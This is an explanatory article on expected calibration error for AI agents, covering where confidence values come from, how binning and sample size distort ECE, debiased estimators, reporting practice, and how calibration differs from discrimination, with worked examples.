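# Expected calibration error and the confidence of multi-step AI agents

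## Confidence and correctness in an agent's decisions

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system's confidence is from its accuracy. Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the system assigns to an output being correct. A system that assigns 0.9 to every answer and gets 60 percent of them right has a large calibration error. If it had assigned 0.6 to the same answers, its calibration error would be zero. ECE averages these gaps across confidence levels, weighting each level by how often it occurs.

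Researchers applied expected calibration error to image and document classifiers, then to language models that answer a question in a single step, and more recently to agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching or calling other software, and reading the results. It makes several decisions before anyone sees an answer, and each decision can come with a confidence value and can be wrong.

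### One question, two searches, one answer

Someone asks an agent which river runs through Marie Curie's birthplace. The agent reasons that it needs the birthplace first, searches for it, and reads a page that gives Warsaw. It searches for the river in Warsaw and finds the Vistula. Then it answers "the Vistula". Each action, together with the reasoning that led to it, is a step, so there are three steps here. The whole sequence of steps on one task is a run. Papers usually call it a trajectory, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as a starting state followed by alternating actions *a* and observations *o*:

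$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$$

Suppose instead that the first page is about Curie's career, and the agent mistakes Paris, where she worked, for her birthplace. The second search correctly finds that the river in Paris is the Seine. The final answer follows from the agent's notes, but it is wrong. The second step was correct as a search for the river in Paris, but not as a contribution to answering the question. Anyone who wants to score single steps has to decide beforehand which sense of "correct" to use, and Lin and colleagues point out that this choice determines what the resulting figures describe. Scoring the whole run is simpler, at least for a question like this one, because it only requires checking whether the answer names the right river.

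The answer may also go to another agent, such as one drafting a short biography that needs a sentence about Curie's home town. This transfer of a result is called a handoff, the sender is the upstream agent, and the receiver is the downstream agent. If the message contains only the words "the Seine", the downstream agent can't tell from it how doubtful the answer is.

### Where a confidence value comes from

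The easiest way to get a confidence value is to instruct the agent to add one to each action or answer, so that it writes, for example, "0.9" after "the Vistula". This works with any model, because it needs only the output text, and it adds almost no computation. However, the number depends on how the request is worded, and models tend to give high, round values. Lin and colleagues also caution that a model produces its stated confidence in the same way as the rest of its text, so the numbers may be well calibrated over many cases without reflecting the model's internal state in any particular one.

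Confidence can also come from the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token it could write. When a decision comes down to a single token, such as "yes" or "no", that token's probability can serve as the confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence this way. For free text, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used a method they called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and an answer the model had proposed, asked whether the answer was true, and took the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

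Token probabilities require more access to the model than its text does, and they have a weakness that matters for agents. Yaldiz and colleagues found that when a model reasons in writing before it decides, the decision token mostly repeats a conclusion the reasoning has already reached. Its probability is then close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. They tested small models on multiple-choice questions and content moderation, but the same thing could happen in the Curie run. Once the agent has written that Curie came from Paris and that the river in Paris is the Seine, "Seine" is a near-certain next word.

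The remaining source of confidence is agreement among repeated runs. If the agent attempts the question ten times, with some randomness in its choices, and seven runs end with the Vistula, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. This method also needs only text output, but ten attempts take ten times as much computation. Someone also has to decide which outputs agree, which is easy for "Vistula" and "the Vistula River" but harder for actions. Lin and colleagues observe that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls may return different results because the environment has changed in between. Disagreement among whole runs therefore reflects both the model's uncertainty and changes in its environment. Agreement also doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. If all ten runs open the career page, misread it and answer the Seine, that wrong answer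 gets a confidence of 1.

Other sources of confidence estimates, such as small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, require access that users of many deployed agents do not have. The estimates can differ for the same answer, which could come with a stated confidence of 0.9, a token probability of 0.99 and an agreement of 0.7. Deciding which to trust requires knowing how accurate each has been in the past.

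### Calibration

A source of confidence is calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that if a model is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration can only be checked across many predictions, because a single run shows only whether the agent was right or wrong. It also depends on the population of tasks, so a source of confidence estimates that is calibrated on one population may not be on another. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The models predicted well on the kinds of question used in training but struggled with calibration on new kinds of task.

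An agent can easily be overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others. Suppose an agent has answered 300 questions like the one about the river. It gave 200 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 140 of those (70 percent) were right, so it was overconfident by 0.2, the amount by which its confidence exceeded its accuracy. It gave the other 100 answers a confidence of 0.5, and 60 were right, so it was underconfident by 0.1. The two errors have different consequences. A user who double-checks every answer with a confidence below 0.8 and accepts the rest would expect about 20 wrong answers among the 200 accepted ones, but would get 60. Underconfidence mainly leads to unnecessary checking.

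With the outcomes in hand, the user can correct the numbers: from now on, read 0.9 as 0.7 and 0.5 as 0.6. This is recalibration, the adjustment of confidence values after the fact with a map fitted to labelled cases (cases where someone has established what was right). The crude map just described, which replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed there, is essentially a method called histogram binning. A smoother one is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found to be often the most effective in their tests. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax, σ. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores **z** by one number *T* before the conversion:

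$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \sigma(\mathbf{z}/T)^{(k)}$$

Here *k* runs over the possible labels and *q̂* is the new confidence. A *T* above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so the classifier still picks the same label and its accuracy does not change. The crude map for the river questions has the same limitation, because the agent still has 200 right answers out of 300.

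A fitted map is reliable only to the extent that new cases resemble the labelled ones. This is a problem for agents because earlier steps create the situations in which later steps begin. Lin and colleagues warn that the cases at late steps may differ in kind from those used to fit a map at early steps. For example, a correction learned from an agent's first searches might do little to calibrate its confidence in its final answers.

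### From weather forecasts to language models

These ideas come from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to score rain forecasts at the U.S. Weather Bureau without tempting forecasters to play the scoring system. He proposed a score based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, under which a forecaster does best by giving an honest estimate. He also checked calibration, three decades before the definition now in common use, by grouping 85 forecasts by their stated probability of rain and comparing those probabilities with how often it rained. The two were related, but not closely enough, and he concluded that the forecaster should recalibrate by adjusting his scale.

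The definition matches one that the statistician A. P. Dawid gave in his 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which he forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. If it rains on only 20 percent of those days, someone using the forecasts might do best to read his "30 percent" as 20. Dawid did not think calibration was enough to make forecasts good, because a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is also well calibrated but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

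Dawid's main result concerns a forecaster who learns the outcome of each forecast before making the next, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability theory. Such a forecaster must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run, however badly he has done so far. Dawid took this as a problem for the theory, because real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and no sensible one would be so sure of himself. In practice, a forecaster's confidence in his own calibration is no evidence that he is well calibrated, so someone has to compare his forecasts with the outcomes.

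Guo and colleagues made that comparison for neural networks in 2017 and found that newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. On a standard set of small images in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.9 percentage points. A 110-layer network of a newer design classified more images correctly, but its gap was 16.5 points, with confidence well above accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced that gap to 1.3 points. They suggested that once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, training can still improve its objective by raising confidence, but they did not claim to have shown causation. The pattern had changed by 2021, when *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues) reported that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated. Greater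 accuracy therefore does not have to come with overconfidence.

In an early study from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. Good calibration also required labelling the options with letters, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration markedly worse. Models trained further on human feedback looked miscalibrated at first, but a simple temperature adjustment mostly fixed this.

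This result too comes from models of its time, and later training methods may not preserve the property. Yaldiz and colleagues tested three small open models from 2025, Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and found them highly overconfident before any further training. On a test of commonsense questions, the 8-billion model was right 80.5 percent of the time, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16.8 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy to 83.8 percent and left the gap at 14.8 points. Most of that small reduction came from higher accuracy, since confidence stayed near 1. Ordinary training on 500 labelled examples raised accuracy only to 81.3 percent but cut the gap to 6.0 points. This difference makes sense because the reinforcement learning reward is the same for a correct answer at 0.6 confidence as for one at 0.99.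 These were single decisions by small models, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for frontier systems or for agents.

### What a number for agents would have to settle

Brier could judge his forecasts by eye from a small table. Researchers with thousands of confidence values from several models want a single number. To compute one, they must first decide how to group the values and how to combine gaps between confidence and accuracy that differ in size and direction. They also need to know how much the result depends on those choices.

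The other question is which of an agent's decisions the figure should cover. Brier's forecaster faced the same decision every time, rain or no rain, but an agent's confidence may refer to the step it has just taken, to its final answer, or to the chance, judged partway through, that the whole run will succeed. Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for runs, and the mistaken Curie run shows why that might be useful. After its second search, the agent could reasonably put 0.95 on the Seine being the river in Paris, but 0.95 is far too high as the probability that the run will give the right answer.

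## How expected calibration error is computed

Once someone has decided which of an agent's decisions to score and what makes each one correct, the calculation is the same for searches, final answers and whole runs. Write *c* for the confidence in a decision and *Y* for its outcome, which is 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it was not. Expected calibration error is then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\,\lvert \Pr(Y=1 \mid c) - c \rvert\,\big]$$

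The expression between the bars is the difference between the accuracy of the decisions at one confidence level and that level. The bars remove the sign, so overconfidence and underconfidence both count as error, and the expectation is the weighted average over all levels. The agent that answered the 300 river questions had a gap of 0.2 on two thirds of its answers and a gap of 0.1 on the rest, so its ECE was about 0.17.

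That calculation was easy because the agent used only two confidence values, each at least 100 times. With token probabilities, an agent may give one decision 0.9137 and the next 0.9142, and never use either value again. The observed accuracy at 0.9137 is 0 or 1, whatever the underlying probability is. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) explains that estimating accuracy at every point of a continuous range requires assuming that it changes smoothly with confidence, which nobody can verify in practice.

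The usual solution is to pool decisions with similar confidence. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE in this form in 2015, and Guo and colleagues used the version that became standard:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into *M* bins of equal width. Bin *m* holds every confidence above (*m* − 1)/*M*, up to and including *m*/*M*.
2. For each bin *B*ₘ, compute the fraction of decisions that were correct, acc(*B*ₘ), and the average confidence, conf(*B*ₘ).
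3. Take the absolute difference between them and multiply it by the bin's share of all *n* decisions.
4. Add up the results.

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The result is an estimate of the expectation above, although both are usually called ECE. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to expand ECE as "estimated calibration error". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a test of language models as forecasters, distinguishes the two. It defines ECE using the true probabilities, explains that these cannot be observed, and reports the binned estimate with ten bins.

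### A hundred decisions in ten bins

Suppose an agent made 100 decisions, 50 with a confidence of 0.95, 30 with 0.75 and 20 with 0.55. With ten bins of equal width, each confidence value falls into its own bin, and the other seven bins are empty.

| Confidence | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.075 |
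| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.020 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 0.74 | +0.07 | 0.110 |

The ECE is 0.11. The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus observed accuracy, is 0.81 − 0.74 = 0.07. The two figures differ by 0.04 because the agent was underconfident in the 20 decisions made at 0.55 confidence, which add 0.02 to the ECE but subtract 0.02 from the signed gap. If the agent had been overconfident at every confidence level, the two figures would have been equal.

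The signed gap therefore shows the overall direction of the error, and ECE shows its typical size. An agent with a signed gap of zero can still have a large ECE if it is too sure of some decisions and not sure enough of others. Guo and colleagues also reported the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, it was 14 percent, while the ECE was under 1 percent. The maximum suits applications where one badly wrong confidence level could do serious harm, but it can depend on very few cases. Guo and colleagues cautioned that it is very sensitive to the bins and less suited to small test sets.

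A reliability diagram plots the bins with confidence on the horizontal axis and observed accuracy on the vertical. If an agent is calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. In the example, the point for 0.95 is well below the diagonal, the point for 0.75 is slightly below, and the point for 0.55 is above. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of decisions behind each point.

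The diagram does not show those numbers. Suppose another agent had the same accuracy at each level, but gave 0.95 to only 10 decisions, 0.75 to 30 and 0.55 to 60. Its diagram would look identical, but its ECE would be 0.09 and its signed gap would be −0.03, which makes it underconfident on the whole. Researchers therefore often print a histogram of the confidence values next to the diagram.

### How the bins change the result

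Putting all 100 decisions into a single bin lowers the ECE from 0.11 to 0.07, although the agent has not changed. The underconfidence at 0.55 now cancels part of the overconfidence before the absolute value is taken. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, and with a single bin ECE always equals the absolute value of the signed gap.

Splitting bins has the opposite effect. If the 100 confidence values had all differed slightly and each had its own bin, every bin would have an accuracy of 0 or 1. A correct decision with a confidence of about 0.95 would have a gap of 0.05, and an incorrect one a gap of 0.95. The ECE would be about 0.33, mostly because a single decision can't be 95 percent correct. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies these as the two problems to account for when estimating ECE: opposite gaps can cancel within a bin, and sampling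 introduces error into the averages.

The treatment of values on a bin's edge can also change the ECE. With four bins of equal width, 0.75 lies on an edge. The rule in the list above puts it in the lower bin with 0.55. The agent was underconfident at 0.55 and overconfident at 0.75, so the gaps almost cancel and the ECE is 0.08. If the code assigns edge values to the upper bin instead, 0.75 joins 0.95. The agent was overconfident at both levels, so nothing cancels and the ECE is 0.11. When agents state confidence in round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, the values will often fall on the edges of ten equal bins. The rule in the list also leaves a confidence of exactly 0 without a bin. This never mattered for image classifiers, whose highest probability is always above 0, but an agent can state a confidence of 0.

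When overconfident and underconfident predictions fall in the same bin, their errors can cancel, which can hide almost all of the error. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 450 predictions at 0.52 confidence, all wrong, and 550 at 0.58, all right. With ten bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The average confidence in that bin is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. Grouping the predictions by their exact confidence would give 0.465.

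Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never larger than the true one. For any set of bins, there are cases in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier with an accuracy of 64.3 percent, recalibrating it on 20,000 images and measuring its calibration on another 25,000. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as large with more bins. Sampling noise also grows with the number of bins, so the increase alone would be weak evidence, but they computed intervals from 1,000 resamples and found it statistically significant.

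This finding affects the best-known success of temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins to measure the gap of 1.3 percentage points that remained after scaling, and some of the error may have cancelled within those bins. Cancellation can't explain an improvement as large as theirs, but it makes 1.3 points an unreliable estimate of the remaining error.

### Equal width or equal mass

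Equal-width bins work badly when most confidence values are close together. Many neural networks give most of their predictions a confidence near 1, so with 10 or 20 bins, one or two bins usually determine the ECE, while others hold few cases. Equal-mass bins are the alternative. Their edges depend on the data, so that each bin holds the same number of cases. Yaldiz and colleagues used equal-mass bins for their Qwen3 models, whose confidence values cluster near 1.

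Nixon and colleagues tested how much such choices affect comparisons between methods. They recalibrated one image classifier with eight methods and ranked the methods using 32 variants of calibration error, which came from five choices with two options each, including equal-width or equal-mass bins and absolute or squared gaps. The rankings differed greatly. For example, temperature scaling came first under standard ECE but fell to fifth when only the bins changed from equal width to equal mass, even though both kinds of bins are valid choices.

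Nixon and colleagues also varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and compared the resulting rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, so equal-mass bins were more stable, but far from perfectly stable. They recommended equal-mass bins, but cautioned that a bin may cover a very wide range of confidence where cases are sparse.

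Equal-mass bins have a further problem when agents state their confidence, because many decisions share the same value. Dividing the 100 decisions into five bins of 20 splits up the 30 decisions at 0.75 and the 50 at 0.95, and which decision goes into which bin depends on the order of the data file. If the file lists correct decisions before incorrect ones, some bins contain only correct decisions, others contain many errors, and the ECE comes out at 0.23. Keeping equal values together avoids this. For an agent that uses only a few distinct values, the simplest approach is to give each value its own bin, provided each occurs often enough.

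Nixon and colleagues found another form of cancellation that no choice of bin edges can remove. Standard ECE pools all categories, so a classifier's overconfidence about cats can cancel its underconfidence about dogs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, histogram binning reduced a classifier's ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the average of the errors computed separately for each category fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. They recommend measuring calibration by category. For an agent, ECE could similarly be computed separately for different kinds of decision, such as searches and final answers.

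### Chance gaps in small samples

Every absolute gap is zero or positive, so chance deviations add up instead of averaging out. Consider an agent that gives a confidence of 0.5 to decisions that each have a probability of 0.5 of being correct. It is perfectly calibrated, and its true ECE is 0. In a sample of ten such decisions, however, exactly five are correct only about a quarter of the time. Averaging the gap over every possible number *k* of correct decisions gives

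$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{k}{10} - 0.5\right| = \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\frac{1}{2^{10}}\left|\frac{k}{10} - 0.5\right| \approx 0.12$$

With 100 decisions in the bin, the expected gap is about 0.04, and with 1,000 it is about 0.013. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Adding more bins of ten decisions does not reduce the average gap, because every gap counts as positive and so they cannot cancel out.

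Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated this bias with realistic confidence values. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model with outputs like those of a 110-layer image classifier, then computed its ECE from samples of 200 cases in 15 equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, the estimated error was systematically large, although the true error was zero. The bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, because any deviation from the diagonal then counts as error. For a badly calibrated model, chance can also make a gap look smaller than it is.

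The same kind of simulation helps interpret the ECE of 0.11. If the 100 confidence values stay the same but each decision is correct with exactly its stated probability, the ECE averages about 0.05. An ECE of 0.05 in this sample would therefore not be evidence of miscalibration, and 0.11 is about twice what chance alone would produce on average. This simulation assumes that the decisions are independent, which steps from the same run often are not.

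Most of the evidence comes from the decisions at 0.95. A calibrated agent would get about 47.5 of those 50 right, usually within about 3 of that by chance, so 40 is too few. At 0.55, a calibrated agent would get 11 of 20 right, and the observed 13 is well within the range of chance. At 0.75, the observed 21 is close to the expected 22.5. The data therefore support the conclusion that the agent is overconfident when it states 0.95, but not that it is underconfident at 0.55, although it appears underconfident there in the reliability diagram.

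Roelofs and colleagues also estimated how much data it takes to detect miscalibration. They allowed a false alarm rate of 5 percent and spread the simulated confidence values evenly from 0 to 1. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10 percentage points before the tests detected it reliably. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 cases. These limits apply to a root-mean-square version of calibration error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. This gives more weight to large gaps. For the 100 decisions, the result is 0.118, compared with an ECE of 0.11. The limits for ordinary ECE will differ somewhat, but an evaluation with a few hundred agent runs is unlikely to support a claim about a difference of one or two points.

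### Estimators that correct the bias

One remedy is to estimate how much of each squared gap is due to chance and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues took this debiased estimator from meteorology. For the squared calibration error it is

$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}}^2 = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\big(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)}{|B_m| - 1}\right]$$

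The fraction on the right estimates the squared gap that chance would produce in a bin of that size. In the example, the uncorrected sum is 0.0140 and the correction is 0.0062, which leaves 0.0078. The correction therefore lowers the calibration error, which is the square root of the sum, from 0.118 to 0.088. For the decisions at 0.75 and 0.55, the correction is larger than the squared gap, so all the remaining error comes from the decisions at 0.95.

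Kumar and colleagues proved that the debiased estimator needs far fewer cases than the uncorrected one when there are many bins. The number needed for a given relative precision grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in direct proportion to it. The proof assumes that no bin is nearly empty, and the formula divides by zero if a bin has only one case. For this reason *h-calibration* (2025), a paper on recalibrating classifiers, does not use a debiased estimator with equal-width bins. Kumar and colleagues also proposed a correction for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps. It gave more accurate estimates in their image experiments, but they did not prove that it always would.

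Roelofs and colleagues developed a different method, which uses the data to choose the number of bins. They assume that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. The procedure starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time, as long as accuracy rises or stays level from each bin to the next. If accuracy drops between bins, the procedure returns to the previous number of bins and computes the calibration error there. They treat a drop as a sign that the bins have become too small and the estimate has started to follow noise.

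To compare the methods, the researchers needed data with a known true error. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers, fitted one curve to the distribution of confidence and another to the accuracy at each confidence level, and generated artificial samples from the curves. Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins for all three binned estimators tested. The method with the growing number of bins did best on the data generated from these curves, especially when samples were small. On simulated models with perfect calibration, the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins was better. Both methods were more accurate than the standard calculation, and the choice between them depends on how well calibrated one expects the system to be.

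The choice of estimation method also affected decisions about recalibration. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues picked the best of three recalibration methods, first using their fitted curves and then using the estimated calibration errors. The standard estimate matched the curves' pick in only three cases, while their own method matched it in seven. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) has since used their method for all of its calibration measurements. The method's central assumption is less secure for language models. Roelofs and colleagues justified it for classifiers whose training fits probabilities to data, but nothing guarantees that an agent is right more often when it writes "0.9" than when it writes "0.8".

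Recalibration can also make the confidence values easier to score. Kumar and colleagues proposed a method that fits a smooth curve to labelled cases, divides the curve's outputs into equal-mass bins, and replaces each output with the average for its bin. The recalibrated system then uses a limited set of values, each of which recurs often enough to be scored separately, so errors at different values cannot cancel out. With 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins per category, the method's calibration error was 35 percent lower than that of histogram binning. The method loses some detail, since cases that had different confidence values now share one.

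*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes that the binned estimate of the root-mean-square error converges to the true value only if the bins adapt to the data. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that such an estimate is biased even as a measure of the binned error, but that the bias becomes negligible as the sample grows, provided that the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. Together these results suggest using more bins as data accumulate, but adding them slowly enough that the number of cases in each bin also increases. They do not determine how many bins to use for a sample of a given size, such as 300 agent runs.

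*V-ECE* (2026) uses the fact that ordinary ECE can be estimated without knowing the size of the gap at each confidence level, as long as one knows whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident there. For the 100 decisions, total confidence exceeds the number of correct decisions by 7.5 at 0.95 and by 1.5 at 0.75. At 0.55, the number correct exceeds total confidence by 2. Adding these and dividing by 100 gives 0.11. If someone wrongly assumed overconfidence at 0.55, they would subtract the 2 and get 0.07, which is the signed gap again.

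The method estimates these directions by fitting a recalibration map. The estimate is unbiased wherever the map gets the direction right, even if it gets the size of the gap wrong. A wrong direction adds bias in proportion to the true gap, so mistakes at almost calibrated confidence levels add little bias. The fit should use separate data, because directions taken from the same decisions would turn every chance gap into a positive contribution.

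### Small changes, large jumps

ECE is discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in confidence can change the result by a large amount. Better estimators can't fix this because the problem is in the definition of ECE. Suppose an agent gives every decision a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right. Its ECE is 0. Now suppose its confidence is 0.501 for the decisions that turn out to be correct and 0.499 for the others. Accuracy is then 1 at a confidence of 0.501 and 0 at a confidence of 0.499, so the ECE rises to 0.499.

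The jump makes some sense because the tiny difference now separates correct from incorrect decisions perfectly, and a recalibration map could use it. But to a user who reads the numbers as probabilities, both still mean about 50 percent. Binning does not reliably solve the problem. Five equal bins put 0.499 and 0.501 together, which gives an ECE of 0, while ten equal bins separate them at 0.5, which gives an ECE of 0.499.

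Jarosław Błasiok and co-authors have developed measures that avoid such jumps. One is the average distance the confidence values would have to move to become calibrated. In this example that distance is at most 0.001, because moving every value back to 0.5 is enough. Another replaces the bins with a smooth average, in which each decision affects the estimated accuracy most at nearby confidence levels and less at distant ones.

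A smooth average still depends on choosing how quickly a prediction's influence fades with distance, and that choice can matter as much as the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues included one such estimator, the kernel density estimator, in their comparison. It had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones. They suspected that its settings suited the artificial example its inventors had tested it on, but not the skewed confidence values of real classifiers. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* describes a related estimator that converges to the true error with unlimited data, but notes that the best settings for finite samples remain unclear.

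### What a paper needs to report

Lin and colleagues conclude from this literature that no correction turns an estimate from arbitrarily chosen bins into the definitive value. A paper should therefore describe the calculation in enough detail for others to repeat it. It should state the number of bins, whether they have equal width or equal mass, how values on an edge or shared by many decisions are assigned, and whether the gaps are squared or taken as absolute values. Publishing the confidence and outcome of every decision is better still, because readers can then try other bins.

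The number of cases matters just as much, in total and in each bin. Small samples raise ECE, so a system tested on 200 tasks can look worse than an equally well calibrated one tested on 5,000. A fair comparison uses the same tasks and the same bins for both systems, so the figures from Guo and colleagues, who used equal-width bins, should not be ranked with those from Yaldiz and colleagues, who used equal-mass bins. It also helps to report the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated system would show with the same confidence values, along with an interval from resampling. When several decisions come from the same run, the resampling should draw whole runs.

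Readers also need the accuracy, the mean confidence and the distribution of confidence values to interpret ECE. Yaldiz and colleagues argue for reading ECE with the reliability diagram and the histogram, because confidence values that cluster tightly are of little practical use even if the ECE is low.

For agents, a paper has to specify what the confidence refers to, how the researchers obtained it, and who or what judged whether the decisions were correct. If the researchers recalibrated the confidence values, they should name the data they used and keep it separate from the test data. A usable report of the example might read: "On 100 final answers, one per task, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.11 (absolute gaps, ten equal-width bins, with 50, 30 and 20 answers in the three occupied bins). Accuracy was 0.74 and mean confidence was 0.81. A perfectly calibrated agent with the same confidence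 values would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average."

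## What calibration adds to task accuracy

A user who knows only that an agent's accuracy is 0.74 can expect about 26 wrong answers in the next hundred but can't tell which, so they have to either rely on all the answers or check them all. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails on specific tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they have no way to predict when the second will fail.

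A confidence value for each decision can provide information that task accuracy lacks if it meets two conditions. It must tend to be higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, and the user must be able to read it as a probability and weigh it against the harm a mistake would cause. Agents with the same accuracy can meet both conditions, one, or neither.

### Four agents with the same accuracy

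Suppose a shop uses an agent to decide refund requests, and an employee can either accept a decision or check it. A wrong decision that goes through costs 10. A check costs 2 and repairs any error. If a decision has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs 10(1 − *p*) on average, so checking is cheaper when

$$10(1-p) > 2, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.8$$

At exactly 0.8, the two options cost the same. Suppose four agents each decide 100 requests and get 80 right, and an employee takes their confidence at face value.

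| Agent | Confidence | Right decisions | ECE | Employee's response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 on all 100 | 80 | 0.15 | Accepts all | 200 |
| B | 0.95 on 60, 0.575 on 40 | 57 and 23 | 0 | Checks the 40 | 110 |
| C | 0.80 on all 100 | 80 | 0 | Accepts all or checks all | 200 |
| D | 0.99 on 60, 0.85 on 40 | 57 and 23 | 0.134 | Accepts all | 200 |

Without confidence values, the employee would pay 200 whether they checked all 100 decisions or none, because 100 checks cost as much as 20 errors. If the employee knew which 20 decisions were wrong, they would check only those and pay 40.

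Only agent B lowers the cost. The employee accepts the 60 decisions that B makes with 0.95 confidence and loses 30 because 3 of them are wrong. Checking the other 40 costs 80, for a total of 110. With agent A, the employee checks nothing and expects to lose 50, but loses 200. With agent C, the employee also pays 200, but knows this in advance.

Agent D sorts its decisions into the same two groups as B, but both of its confidence values are above 0.8, so the employee accepts everything. Once the employee has enough labelled decisions to recalibrate D, reading 0.99 as 0.95 and 0.85 as 0.575, the cost falls to 110. Recalibrating A only changes its 0.95 to 0.80, which corrects the employee's expectations but leaves the cost at 200.

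B and D show at least some discrimination, the statistical term for how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. A and C show none. Calibration is a different property, which B and C have and A and D lack. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also treats discrimination and calibration as separate questions about an agent's predictability.

Real models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy was 88.1 percent with ordinary training and 88.8 percent with reinforcement learning, but its ECE was 3.9 and 10.7 points, respectively. On a test set from a different source, the accuracies were 86.8 and 86.2 percent, and the ECE was 6.8 and 13.5 points.

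### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0)$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every right decision has higher confidence than every wrong one. Random confidence values would give 0.5 on average. Agent B has 80 right and 20 wrong decisions, which make 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong decision. The right decision has higher confidence in 57 × 17 = 969 pairs and lower confidence in 23 × 3 = 69. The other 562 pairs are ties, and each counts as half, so AUROC is (969 + 281)/1,600, or about 0.78. Agent D also gets 0.78, because AUROC depends only on the order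 of the confidence values. Agents A and C get 0.5, because all their pairs are ties.

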